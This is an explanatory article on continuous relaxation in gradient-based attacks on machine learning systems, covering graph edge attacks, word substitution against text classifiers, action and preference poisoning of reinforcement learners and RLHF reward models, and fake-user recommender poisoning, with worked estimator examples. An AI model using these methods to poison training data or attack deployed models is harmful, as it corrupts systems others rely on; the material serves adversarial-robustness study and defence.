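# Continuous relaxation of discrete choices in gradient-based attacks

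## The attacker's problem: choosing from a finite set

Continuous relaxation is a technique from mathematical optimisation that replaces a choice from a finite set with a variable that can take fractional values. For example, the choice of whether to make a change becomes a number between 0 and 1, which an optimiser can improve in small steps and convert back into a yes or no at the end. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning systems borrowed the technique because their most successful general tool, the gradient, works on continuous quantities, while many attackers can only choose among distinct moves, labels or words.

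The system under attack is called the learner, or victim. Many learners also choose from a finite set. A game-playing policy selects one of a few moves, a classifier returns one label, a recommender fills a short list from a catalogue, and a language model generates text by picking one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates evasion attacks on machine learning, which alter the inputs to a trained model, from poisoning attacks, which interfere with training, most often through the data. In an evasion attack on a shop's recommender, an attacker might edit one customer's purchase history to change what the shop recommends to her. In a poisoning attack, the attacker might register fake customers before the shop trains the recommender.

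Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the learner, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most query the learner and read its answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between. This matters for relaxation because computing the learner's gradients directly requires access to its internals. Attackers without that access often train a substitute model on similar data, use gradients to attack the substitute, and hope that the attack also works on the original learner. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), most black-box poisoning attacks up to that time used this method. Few real attackers have white-box access, and researchers assume it mainly to measure the worst case.

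### Five choices with one form

A reinforcement learner acts, receives a reward and a new situation from the environment, and adjusts its policy. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) places an attacker between the learner and the environment. The learner chooses one action, the attacker passes a different one to the environment, and the learner attributes the outcome to the action it chose. The change can be slight when the controls are continuous. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) gives the example of a car whose driving agent steers 90 degrees to the left, and the attacker changes the angle to 100. If the learner instead has four moves on a game board, the attacker can't make such a small change, because it must either leave the move alone or substitute one of the other three.

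Preference learning uses people's comparisons of two options, such as two chatbot answers, commonly to train a reward model that scores options. The attacker can flip a comparison. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the attacker swaps the chosen and rejected answers on targeted topics. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) cap the number of flips, reasoning that an attacker can create only so many fake accounts and pay off only so many annotators.

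To attack a recommender, the attacker chooses which items a fake user rates. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, describe early fake profiles made by hand, which gave a high score to the item being promoted and low scores to random others. To attack a graph classifier, the attacker can choose which edges to change. In a citation network, for example, papers are nodes and citations are edges, and the classifier infers a paper's topic partly from its neighbours. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, let the attacker insert and delete edges as long as no node ends up isolated and the distribution of edges per node stays almost the same.

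The last case is text, where the attacker replaces words so that a classifier errs but a human reader would not. Making only a few edits does not guarantee that the human reader will be unaffected. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) points out that inserting the single word "not" can negate a whole sentence.

All five choices fit one template. Number the candidate changes from 1 to n, and let uᵢ be 1 if the attacker makes change i and 0 otherwise. Write f(u) for the attacker's gain and k for the budget, the largest number of changes the attacker may make. The problem is then to

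maximise f(u) over u ∈ {0,1}ⁿ, subject to u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≤ k.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, write the edge attack in this form, except that they minimise a loss. Each pair of nodes gets one coordinate, so a graph with N nodes has n = N(N−1)/2 coordinates. For words and actions, each coordinate stands for a position (or moment) together with a substitute, with the added rule that at most one coordinate per position may equal 1. Some attackers instead look for the fewest changes that achieve a fixed goal. For example, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, seek the smallest set of flipped preferences that brings the learner close to a policy of the attacker's choosing.

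The obvious method, trying every set, is infeasible even at modest sizes. Choosing 10 changes from 1,000 candidates gives about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, and a computer testing a billion of them per second would need more than eight million years. Graphs are worse because 1,000 nodes give 499,500 possible edges and about 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ sets of ten.

The attacker's problem is hard because changes interact, not simply because there are so many choices. If every change added a fixed amount to f whatever else the attacker did, the attacker could take the k most valuable changes, leaving out any that hurt. But suppose three available changes shift some quantity by 7, 5 and 5, and the attacker wants a total shift of exactly 10. The 7 comes closest on its own, but no set containing it adds up to 10. Yang and colleagues face essentially this problem, with vectors in place of single numbers. They note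 that even deciding whether any set of flips gets close enough to the target is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### What a gradient attack needs

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and a classifier's loss measures how badly it does on the image's correct label. Raising one pixel by a tiny amount changes the loss slightly, and the change in loss divided by the change in the pixel is the slope for that pixel. The gradient is the list of all 784 slopes. One backward pass through a neural network computes the whole list, using about as much compute as a few ordinary evaluations. An attacker who wants a higher loss therefore knows which way to change each pixel without testing them separately.

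Projected gradient descent repeats this step and keeps the image within bounds. (Since the attacker wants the loss to rise, the steps go uphill; the name comes from descending on the negative loss.) In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, the sign keeps only the direction for each pixel, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves the result to the nearest permitted image. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and may change by at most 0.10, steps of 0.04 take it to 0.54 and 0.58, and the third step, which would reach 0.62, ends at 0.60.

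The method works on pixels because the gradient stays roughly accurate over a small step and every image along the way is a legitimate input. (Stored pixels are whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255, but the steps between them are so small that rounding changes little.) Mądry and colleagues tested how well the gradient guides the attack by restarting it from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image. The loss rose fairly steadily from each starting point and levelled off at similar values. They acknowledge that a few isolated images could still have a much higher loss, but the result suggests that gradient methods would rarely find them.

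A graph edge, unlike a pixel, is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot add 4% of an edge and see whether the attack improves. Zügner and Günnemann point out that this rules out the small real-valued updates on which gradient descent depends. Actions can pose the same problem. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the distance between two discrete actions as 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ, so by that measure every substitute is equally far from the original.

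Sometimes the formula inside the learner accepts fractional values even though the attacker's choices are discrete, so a slope at 0 exists. That slope describes the effect of a tiny change, but the attacker can only make the full change. For example, suppose the gain from a single change is f(u) = u − 2u², where u = 0 means no change and u = 1 means the full change. The slope at u = 0 is +1, which suggests that the change would help, but making it lowers the gain from 0 to f(1) = −1.

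### Steps in the learner's output

The learner's output can also be discrete, which is a problem even for attackers whose own choices are continuous. A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score, and many policies choose actions the same way. Suppose a driving policy scores "brake" at 2.0, "steer" at 1.7 and "accelerate" at 0.3, and an attacker wants to alter the camera image so that the car steers instead of braking. A perturbation that raises "steer" to 1.9 achieves nothing because the car still brakes, but one that raises it to 2.01 succeeds. The attacker's gain is therefore a step function of the pixels, with a slope of zero almost everywhere and an undefined slope at the jump.

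Wu and colleagues encounter the same step functions in preference poisoning. Their attacker wants the reward model to score a target outcome at least as high as other outcomes in as many comparisons as possible, and each comparison adds either 0 or 1 to the total.

The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that the attacker optimises in place of the real goal. Guo and colleagues use the margin loss

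max( s_y − max_{j≠y} s_j + κ, 0 ),

in which s_y is the score of the correct label, the inner maximum is the score of its strongest rival, and κ > 0 is a safety margin. With κ = 0.1 the driving example starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.2 once "steer" reaches 1.9, so progress registers before the action changes. The surrogate can also mislead. Halving it may gain the attacker nothing, and when an attack has many targets the optimiser may go on improving cases that the attacker has already won. Xu and colleagues offer a version of the margin loss that stops rewarding a node once the classifier errs on it by κ. Their alternative, based on cross-entropy (the standard training loss of classifiers), has no such stopping point.

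A surrogate loss smooths the learner's output but not the attacker's options. Either can be discrete without the other. In the attack on the camera image, only the output is discrete. Yang and colleagues measure success by a continuous distance between the trained and target policies, but their attacker must flip whole labels. In Wu and colleagues' attack, both the output and the attacker's options are discrete.

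### When the learner trains after the attack

In an evasion attack the learner stands still, and evaluating f(u) takes one run of the model. Poisoning adds a level. The attacker changes the data, the victim trains on them, and only the resulting model determines the gain:

maximise F(θ*(u)), where θ*(u) minimises the training loss L(θ, u).

Here θ stands for the learner's parameters and L(θ, u) for its loss on the data after the changes u. The attacker's gain F depends on those changes only through the trained parameters θ*(u), as the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) notes for poisoning in general. Zhao and colleagues use this two-level form for attacks that add fake users, and Zügner and Günnemann use it for attacks that change edges.

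Every exact evaluation of f now requires a training run. If training takes one minute, testing 1,000 label flips individually takes almost 17 hours, and testing pairs of flips would take longer still.

Gradients are harder to obtain too. Suppose for the moment that u could vary continuously. By the chain rule, the slope of F with respect to u requires ∂θ*/∂u, the rate at which the trained parameters respond to the data. Training ends where the gradient of L with respect to θ is zero, and it must end at such a point for every u. Differentiating that condition gives

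∂θ*/∂u = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂u,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the parameters. For a model with a million parameters H has 10¹² entries, and Wu and colleagues name its inversion as the reason why this approach scales poorly. They add that neural networks have no single minimum for training to reach, so the outcome also depends on a random starting point that the attacker does not know. Zügner and Günnemann differentiate through the successive steps of training instead, which avoids the inverse but is expensive in time and memory. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) attributes the appeal of heuristic poisoning attacks to this computational burden.

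Choosing which comparisons to flip can be hard even when the second level is simple, as in the case that Yang and colleagues study. Their victim uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the policy's probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping comparison i therefore shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector, whatever the parameters are. The attacker needs only a set of flips whose vectors add up to a known target, and can check a candidate set by addition, with no retraining. The problem is still NP-hard.

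An attacker can let u take fractional values, which restores a gradient to follow but ends at a point that may not correspond to any real set of changes. Or the attacker can consider only real changes and test a well-chosen few, evaluating each one. Guo and colleagues report that their relaxed attack on text beats earlier word-replacement heuristics. Wu and colleagues compared a gradient method with a rule that flips the comparisons most similar to the target outcome, and found that the rule was often competitive and occasionally far better. When should an attacker relax the choice, and when should they search over it directly?

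## How a discrete choice is made continuous

To relax a choice, an attacker keeps the objective f but enlarges the set of points where the optimiser can evaluate it. The real choices are the vertices (corners) of this larger set, and the points between them are mixtures, such as 0.3 of a graph edge. Mixtures exist only inside the learner's formulas, or a copy of them, so the optimisation works only if those formulas give a sensible result for a mixture.

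### Yes-or-no choices

In their attack on graphs, Xu and colleagues let each uᵢ take any value from 0 to 1 and turn the budget into a limit on the sum:

0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ 1 for every i, and u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≤ k.

If k is a whole number, the vertices of this region correspond exactly to the sets of at most k changes. A value of 0.3 gives a missing edge a weight of 0.3 and lowers an existing edge from 1 to 0.7. Graph convolutional networks accept such weights without modification because they multiply each neighbour's features by a number for the connecting edge before adding them up. For label flips, the attacker can replace the training loss on an example with (1 − u) times the loss on the original label plus u times the loss on the flipped label.

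The attacker then runs projected gradient descent on this region. Let a be the point after a gradient step, before the projection. Xu and colleagues prove that the projection has a simple form. First, clip every coordinate to the range from 0 to 1. If the clipped coordinates add up to k or less, the projection is finished. Otherwise, subtract the same number μ from every coordinate of a before clipping,

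Π(a)ᵢ = min(1, max(0, aᵢ − μ)),

and choose μ so that the results add up to exactly k.

Suppose the budget is 2 and a gradient step ends at (1.3, 0.8, 0.5, −0.2). Clipping gives (1, 0.8, 0.5, 0), which adds up to 2.3. Subtracting μ = 0.15 from each coordinate before clipping gives (1, 0.65, 0.35, 0), which adds up to 2. The first coordinate stays at 1 because it overshot by more than μ. Xu and colleagues find μ by bisection. Since the total never increases as μ rises, they can start with an interval that must contain the answer and keep halving it. In this example the interval runs from −1.2 to 1.3, and twelve halvings locate μ to within 0.001. Each round therefore takes little computation, even with hundreds of thousands of possible edges.

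After the last round, the attacker has a list of fractions, one per edge. Xu and colleagues treat each fraction as a probability and decide by random draw whether to select that edge.

### One choice among many

An attacker who substitutes a game move or a word must pick exactly one of n options. The relaxed version gives each option i a weight pᵢ ≥ 0 and requires the weights to sum to 1. The possible weight vectors form a simplex. With three options, the simplex is a triangle, and its corner (0, 1, 0) represents the second option.

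Projection works much as it did for the budget. The attacker subtracts the same μ from every weight and sets negative results to zero, choosing μ so that the weights sum to 1. If a step leaves the weights at (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), projection with μ = 0.2 moves them to (0.7, 0.3, 0). The third option now has a weight of exactly zero, and a few more steps in the same direction would reach a vertex.

The softmax function makes projection unnecessary. The attacker optimises scores s₁, …, sₙ, which can be any real numbers, and computes the weights from them:

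pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T).

The temperature T sets how strongly the highest score dominates. Three actions with scores 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1, and about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so the optimiser can approach a vertex but not reach it.

Henaff, Whitney and LeCun (2017), in *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions*, used softmax weights for planning. They first trained a network to predict the next state and reward from the current state and an action. To plan, they started from random scores for every action in a sequence, adjusted the scores by gradient steps to raise the total predicted reward, and then replaced each set of weights with the nearest vertex. An attacker could use the same procedure to look for harmful substitute actions.

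Training a predictor only on whole actions does not constrain its output for a mixture of them. Henaff and colleagues therefore added random noise to the actions when they trained theirs. They showed the effect on a one-step test problem with two actions, coded as −1 and +1. Without noise, the trained network's predicted cost had bumps between the two codes, where a gradient method can get stuck. With noise, the predicted cost fell steadily from the worse action to the better one. An attacker can use the same method when training a substitute model or a model of the environment, but usually cannot retrain the victim to make its output vary smoothly between options.

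A third method, the exponentiated gradient update, works on the weights directly and multiplies instead of adding:

pᵢ ← pᵢ exp(η gᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(η gⱼ),

where g is the gradient of the gain and η the step size. Suppose that the three actions start with equal weights and the gradient is (2, 1, 0). One step with η = 1 gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the softmax weights from before. If the gradient stays the same, a second step gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. In general, starting from equal weights, the method computes the softmax of all the gradients added up so far.

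The formula comes from a trade-off between gain and movement. As *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) sets out for a maximisation problem, each step replaces the objective by its linear approximation and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the current weights. The new weights q maximise

Σᵢ gᵢqᵢ − (1/η) Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Using the squared distance as the penalty in the same trade-off gives projected gradient steps. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) notes that projecting onto the simplex under the divergence means dividing each entry by the sum of the entries. *MirrorCBO* (2025) recommends the method for this simplicity, since ordinary projected gradient descent must compute a projection at every step.

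Exponentiated gradient and gradient descent also differ in how many steps they need to come within ε of the best value. According to *Geometry-Aware Gradient Algorithms for Neural Architecture Search* (2020), the number is proportional to log n/ε² for exponentiated gradient and n/ε² for gradient descent. For a vocabulary of n = 50,000 words, log n is about 11. This guarantee applies to convex problems, and attacks on neural networks are rarely convex, so it can help in choosing which method to try first but doesn't guarantee the outcome.

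### Pushing the weights towards a vertex

All of these methods can stop at a mixture. If 0.5 of one word and 0.5 of another fools the classifier, the attacker still has to choose one of the words. A common remedy is to penalise entropy,

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is zero at a vertex and largest when all weights are equal. With three options the maximum is about 1.10. The weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.83, and the sharper weights at temperature 0.5 have 0.44. The attacker then maximises f(p) − λH(p) and usually raises λ as the attack proceeds.

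Another option is an entropy projection, which enforces a limit after every step. The calculation is easiest with a quadratic version of entropy, 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ², which is also zero at a vertex. The squared distance of p from the centre of the simplex, where every weight is 1/n, equals Σᵢ pᵢ² − 1/n. Requiring the quadratic entropy to be at most δ is therefore the same as requiring p to lie at least

R = √(1 − δ − 1/n)

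from the centre. If p is closer than that, the attacker moves it straight outwards until its distance is R. For example, the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have a quadratic entropy of 0.62. With a limit of 0.5, the projection moves them to about (0.65, 0.27, 0.08). If the move makes a weight negative, the attacker projects back onto the simplex and checks the limit again.

Both remedies favour whichever option is already ahead, without using information about which vertex has the highest gain. An attacker who applies them early may commit to a poor option before the gradients have separated the candidates.

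### Gumbel-softmax

Instead of blending the options, an attacker can keep them whole and choose one at random with probabilities p. Let eᵢ be the vertex for option i. The expected gain is

F(s) = Σᵢ pᵢ f(eᵢ),

which changes smoothly with the scores s even though it involves f only at real choices. An average can't exceed its largest member, so no probabilities can do better than always choosing the best option. Unlike a mixture, then, this objective cannot reward the attacker for a solution that no real choice matches.

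The difficulty is computing the gradient. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) points out that the exact gradient for a choice among n options takes n evaluations of f. If the attacker chooses ten replacement words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ combinations to evaluate, so the attacker has to estimate the gradient from a few random draws. But a draw is a step function of the scores, so a slight change in a score usually leaves the drawn option unchanged.

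Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, independently proposed the same solution. They began with an older method for drawing from a finite set. For each option, take a random number Uᵢ between 0 and 1, convert it into noise from the Gumbel distribution,

gᵢ = −log(−log Uᵢ),

and pick the option with the largest sᵢ + gᵢ. This picks each option with exactly its softmax probability at temperature 1. All the randomness now sits in the noise, which doesn't depend on the scores, and only the last operation, taking the maximum, has steps. Gumbel-softmax replaces that operation by a softmax with its own temperature τ:

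yᵢ = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

To draw one sample by hand, suppose the three actions have scores 2, 1 and 0 and the random numbers are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.60.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score s | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Random number U | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Noise g | −0.19 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| s + g | 1.81 | 2.50 | 0.67 |
| Weight at τ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Weight at τ = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
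| Weight at τ = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 |

Action 2 wins this draw although action 1 has the higher score. Over many draws, action 2 would win about 24% of the time. The temperature τ doesn't affect which action wins. Maddison and colleagues prove that, at every τ, each option's probability of getting the largest weight equals its softmax probability.

The relaxation produces a point on the simplex. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) states that f must be defined and differentiable throughout the interior of the simplex. A language model usually meets this requirement because it represents each word as a list of numbers and can take a weighted average of those lists as input.

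Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, used Gumbel-softmax to find input sentences that make a translation model produce very long outputs. For each position in the sentence, they kept one score per vocabulary word, starting at 1 for the original word and −1 for all others. They fed the model Gumbel-softmax samples instead of words, took gradient steps on the scores, and at the end drew a word for each position from the resulting probabilities. The scores could take any value, so no projection was needed. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the starting scores give the original word a probability of only 0.07%, so the first samples should be close to random sentences.

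### Choosing the temperature

The effect of the temperature follows from the slope of a weight with respect to its own score:

∂yᵢ/∂sᵢ = yᵢ(1 − yᵢ)/τ.

For action 2 in the table, the slope is 0.24 at τ = 1 and about 0.01 at τ = 0.1. Most draws at a low temperature similarly have a clear winner and almost no slope. But if two options nearly tie, both weights are close to 0.5, and the slope is about 2.5 at τ = 0.1 and about 25 at τ = 0.01. A low temperature therefore produces many estimates near zero and a few very large ones. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) warns of both the vanishing gradients and the high variance, and starts at a higher temperature before lowering it to a value still well above zero.

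At a high temperature the slopes are steady, but they describe how f behaves at mixtures, which may differ from its behavior at real options. The resulting error is a bias, so extra draws do not reduce it. Maddison and colleagues trained a network with relaxed yes-or-no units at a range of temperatures. At high temperatures the units settled on intermediate values, and the network performed worse once the researchers made the units discrete.

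The bias can grow over a sequence of choices. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) compared Gumbel-softmax estimates with the exact gradient in a multi-step simulation. At τ = 0.1, the average estimate stayed close to the exact gradient throughout. At τ = 1, the individual estimates varied little, but their average drifted further from the exact gradient with each time step. An attacker who relaxes a long series of actions will probably face the same problem, and could not detect it by checking whether repeated estimates agree.

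Theory is only a loose guide to the right temperature. Maddison and colleagues show that for n options, samples never cluster around a point inside the simplex when τ is at or below 1/(n − 1). That threshold is 0.5 for three actions but 0.00002 for 50,000 words, which is too low for useful gradients. Huijben and colleagues report that the best temperature in experiments was often above the threshold, and that most users either fix τ between 0.1 and 1 or lower it gradually from between 1 and 5 to between 0.1 and 0.5. Jang and colleagues found that many cooling schedules worked, but the experiments in *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (2023) needed a minimum temperature and still needed gradient clipping, because gradients occasionally exploded and would have made training fail.

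### The straight-through estimator

An attacker can avoid feeding mixtures to the learner by using the straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the discrete value, and the backward pass treats the step as if it were smooth. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) described and named this method in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, for networks whose units output 0 or 1.

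In software it takes one line. Let z be the drawn option as a list of zeros and a single one, and y the softmax weights. The attacker feeds the learner

y + stopgrad(z − y),

where stopgrad marks a quantity that the software treats as a constant when it computes derivatives. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a construction of this kind to simulate chemical-style reactions exactly while still obtaining gradients. The value of the expression is z, since y cancels, but its derivative is that of y. The term has a second use in the literature. As *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes, some researchers reserve it for the cruder rule that replaces the derivative of the step by a constant, usually 1.

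The learner now receives only real options, but the attacker still needs the slope of f at those options, and the slope can point the wrong way. Take again the gain f(u) = u − 2u², where making the change lowers the gain from 0 to −1. If the attacker makes the change with probability p, the expected gain is −p, so its slope with respect to p is −1 and the attacker should reduce p to zero. The straight-through estimate is the slope of f at whichever option the attacker draws: f′(0) = 1 without the change and f′(1) = −3 with it. On average this gives

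(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−3) = 1 − 4p.

At p = 0.1 the average estimate is +0.6, so the attack raises p and makes the harmful change more often. It settles at p = 0.25, where the average estimate is zero and the expected gain is −0.25.

The error arises because the estimator extends the slope at one option in a straight line to the other. If f is a straight line between the options, the average estimate is exact. A later estimator, ReinMax, reduces the error by averaging the slopes at both ends. In the example, this gives the correct answer, (1 − 3)/2 = −1, and it does so for every quadratic f. But ReinMax's estimates are noisier. In a generative image model that Wang and Bui trained, they had a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7 for straight-through.

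Jang and colleagues also combined the straight-through idea with Gumbel-softmax. The forward pass uses the option with the largest sᵢ + gᵢ, and the backward pass uses the derivative of the Gumbel-softmax weights. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) points out that the temperature τ then affects only the backward pass. The attacker can therefore keep τ high and still test real options.

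Lowering the temperature reduces the bias of this version but may not remove it. Wang and Bui associate a small τ with low bias and high variance, while *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) proves that some bias can remain even as τ approaches zero. Bias can remain because the estimator uses only the slopes of f at the real options, and for most functions those slopes do not determine how much f changes from one option to another. The variance is easier to reduce. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) averages the backward pass over many noise values that would all have produced the same draw. This lowers the variance without changing the average estimate, which makes lower temperatures usable, though Wang and Bui put the running time at about three times that of the other estimators.

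### The score-function estimator

Another estimator of the same gradient needs neither a mixture nor any slope of f. The score-function estimator, which reinforcement learning researchers know as REINFORCE, draws an option z, observes the gain f(z), and computes

f(z) · ∇ log p(z),

where the gradient is with respect to the scores (or directly with respect to a probability). The attacker makes an option more likely in proportion to the gain it brought. Since ∇p(z) = p(z) ∇ log p(z), the average over all draws is Σ f(z) ∇p(z), the exact gradient of the expected gain. The estimator is therefore unbiased. Because f enters only through its value, it can contain steps or be a black box that the attacker can only query.

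The drawback is noise. In the example with p = 0.1, on average one draw in ten makes the change and has the estimate f(1)/p = −10, and the other nine have 0, since f(0) = 0. The average estimate is the correct −1, but the standard deviation is 3. The attacker would need 100 score-function draws to bring the standard error down to 0.3. Straight-through estimates have a standard deviation of 1.2, though their average is wrong. Jang and colleagues note that the variance of score-function estimates grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the draw, so larger choices are noisier.

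The attacker usually reduces this noise by subtracting a baseline b from the gain, which rewards an option for doing better than expected and leaves the average estimate unchanged. In the example, using the expected gain of −0.1 as the baseline cuts the standard deviation only from 3 to about 2.7. A baseline of −0.9 would remove the noise completely, but the attacker would need to know both gains already to find it. REBAR, a method Wang and Bui describe, uses the gain at a Gumbel-softmax sample as a correction that varies with the noise. The estimate is less noisy and still unbiased, but f must again accept mixtures.

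Experiments outside security show how much the noise can matter. Jang and colleagues trained networks with ten-way random choices to complete the lower half of handwritten digits. The test loss was 73.1 with the score-function estimator, 61.8 with straight-through and 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax. But a score-function method with better noise reduction can be competitive. Maddison and colleagues compared their relaxation with two such methods on models that generate images, and the score-function methods generally did better with linear layers and worse with nonlinear ones. *MuProp* (2015) likewise presents an unbiased estimator that clearly beats straight-through on certain tasks. The researchers could draw millions of samples with little computation in these experiments, but an attacker who must retrain the victim to observe each gain can't.

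### Embeddings and ratings

The constructions so far attach a weight or a probability to every option, which requires many variables when the vocabulary or catalogue is large. Neural networks usually first convert a word or item into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and an attacker with access to the network's internals can optimise this embedding directly. The attacker starts from the embedding of the original word, adds a small multiple of the gradient at each step, and finally chooses the word whose embedding is nearest to the result. With 768 numbers per embedding, replacing ten words involves 7,680 variables, compared with 500,000 for weights over a vocabulary of 50,000.

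A weighted average of embeddings always lies among the real ones, but an embedding that moves freely can end up far from all of them, in a region where the network was never trained. It can also move too little to change the word. Suppose the original word is at (0, 0) and the closest substitute is at (1, 0). If the attack ends at (0.4, 0.1), the nearest word is still the original. Some attackers therefore snap to the nearest word at every step, compute the gradient there, and apply it to the free-moving point. This is the straight-through idea with the nearest word in place of the random draw.

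Integer ratings are the simplest case because they have an order, unlike game moves such as "left" and "jump". A rating of 3.4 stars lies between 3 and 4. The attacker lets each of a fake user's ratings take any value from 1 to 5, clips it to that range after every gradient step, and rounds it at the end. Many recommenders accept fractional ratings without modification because they learn by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Rounding changes each rating by at most half a star, but the changes can add up over hundreds of ratings.

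The attacker must also choose which items to rate. Most recommenders treat an unrated item as missing, not as a very low rating, so lowering a rating from 1 to 0 does not remove it from the profile. The attacker therefore needs a yes-or-no variable uᵢ for each item, with a budget on their sum. To make this choice continuous, the attacker can let uᵢ take any value between 0 and 1 and multiply the squared error for item i by uᵢ, so that the rating counts in proportion. The attacker can then adjust the rating rᵢ and the choice uᵢ together, but must convert both back to whole numbers before registering the fake user.

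## Returning to a discrete choice, and what is lost

A relaxed attack ends with a list of fractions, which the attacker must turn into whole changes. The conversion can lose much of what the optimiser gained, and some of that gain may never have been achievable in a real attack.

### Ways to round

When the attacker picks one option among many, the simplest rule is to take the option with the largest weight. For yes-or-no choices, the attacker can make every change whose value exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, or the k changes with the highest values. With a budget of 2, both rules select the first two changes from the point (1, 0.65, 0.35, 0), but the rules can also give different results. The values of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2) add up to 2, which is within the budget, yet the threshold selects three changes. If five changes have a value of 0.4 each, the threshold selects none. Taking the top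 k never exceeds the budget, though it must break such ties arbitrarily and may include changes that weaken the attack.

Xu and colleagues treat the fractions as probabilities, draw each edge independently, and repeat the whole draw 20 times. Among the draws that stay within the budget, they keep the one that makes the classifier get the most nodes wrong. This choice is based on the attacker's real goal, whereas the optimiser used a surrogate loss.

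A point that uses the whole budget selects k changes on average, so some draws select too many. If k is 250 and all the fractions are small, the number selected has a standard deviation of about 16, and slightly under half of the draws exceed the budget. The chance that all of 20 draws exceed it is less than one in a million. Finding a good draw is less certain. *Erdős Goes Neural* (Karalias and Loukas, 2020) notes that if a share t of all draws is good enough, m draws include at least one good draw with probability 1 − (1 − t)ᵐ. With 20 draws, this probability is 88% if one draw in ten is good enough and 18% if one in a hundred is.

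*TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022), an attack on text classifiers, also draws 20 candidates at the end. It keeps the most fluent of those that fool the classifier. If none does, it restarts from a new random point, up to ten times. Testing each candidate takes one run of the classifier, but in a poisoning attack it would take a training run.

### Three sources of error

Let x* be the best point of the relaxed region, u* the best discrete choice and û the choice that rounding returns. The total loss has two parts:

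f(x*) − f(û) = [f(x*) − f(u*)] + [f(u*) − f(û)].

The first bracket is the integrality gap and the second is the rounding loss. Only the rounding loss makes the attack weaker than it could have been, because no real attack could have achieved f(x*). The integrality gap still matters, because an objective that scores mixtures too favourably can lead the optimiser away from good vertices.

In practice the attacker rarely finds x*. Attack objectives on neural networks have many local maxima, and gradient steps may stop at a point x̂ with a lower value. The shortfall f(x*) − f(x̂) is the optimisation error. The attacker can observe only the drop from f(x̂) to f(û), which equals the integrality gap plus the rounding loss minus the optimisation error, so a small drop is weak evidence of a good attack. Suppose the relaxed optimum is worth 10 and the best discrete choice 8, but the optimiser stops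 at 7 and rounding returns a choice worth 6. The attacker sees a drop of 1, although the gap and the rounding loss are 2 each.

Unlike f(x̂), the exact value f(x*) would also give a defender an upper limit on what any attack within the budget could gain.

### A false peak between two real choices

Suppose an attacker can make a single change, and the relaxed gain is

g(s) = 4s(1 − s),

where s = 0 means no change and s = 1 the full change. (This is example A.) The relaxed optimum is 1, at s = 0.5, but both real choices gain 0. The integrality gap is 1 and the rounding loss is 0, since there was nothing to find. An attacker who never uses fractions fares no better with the gradient. The slope at s = 0 is 4, which suggests a gain of 4 from a change that gains nothing.

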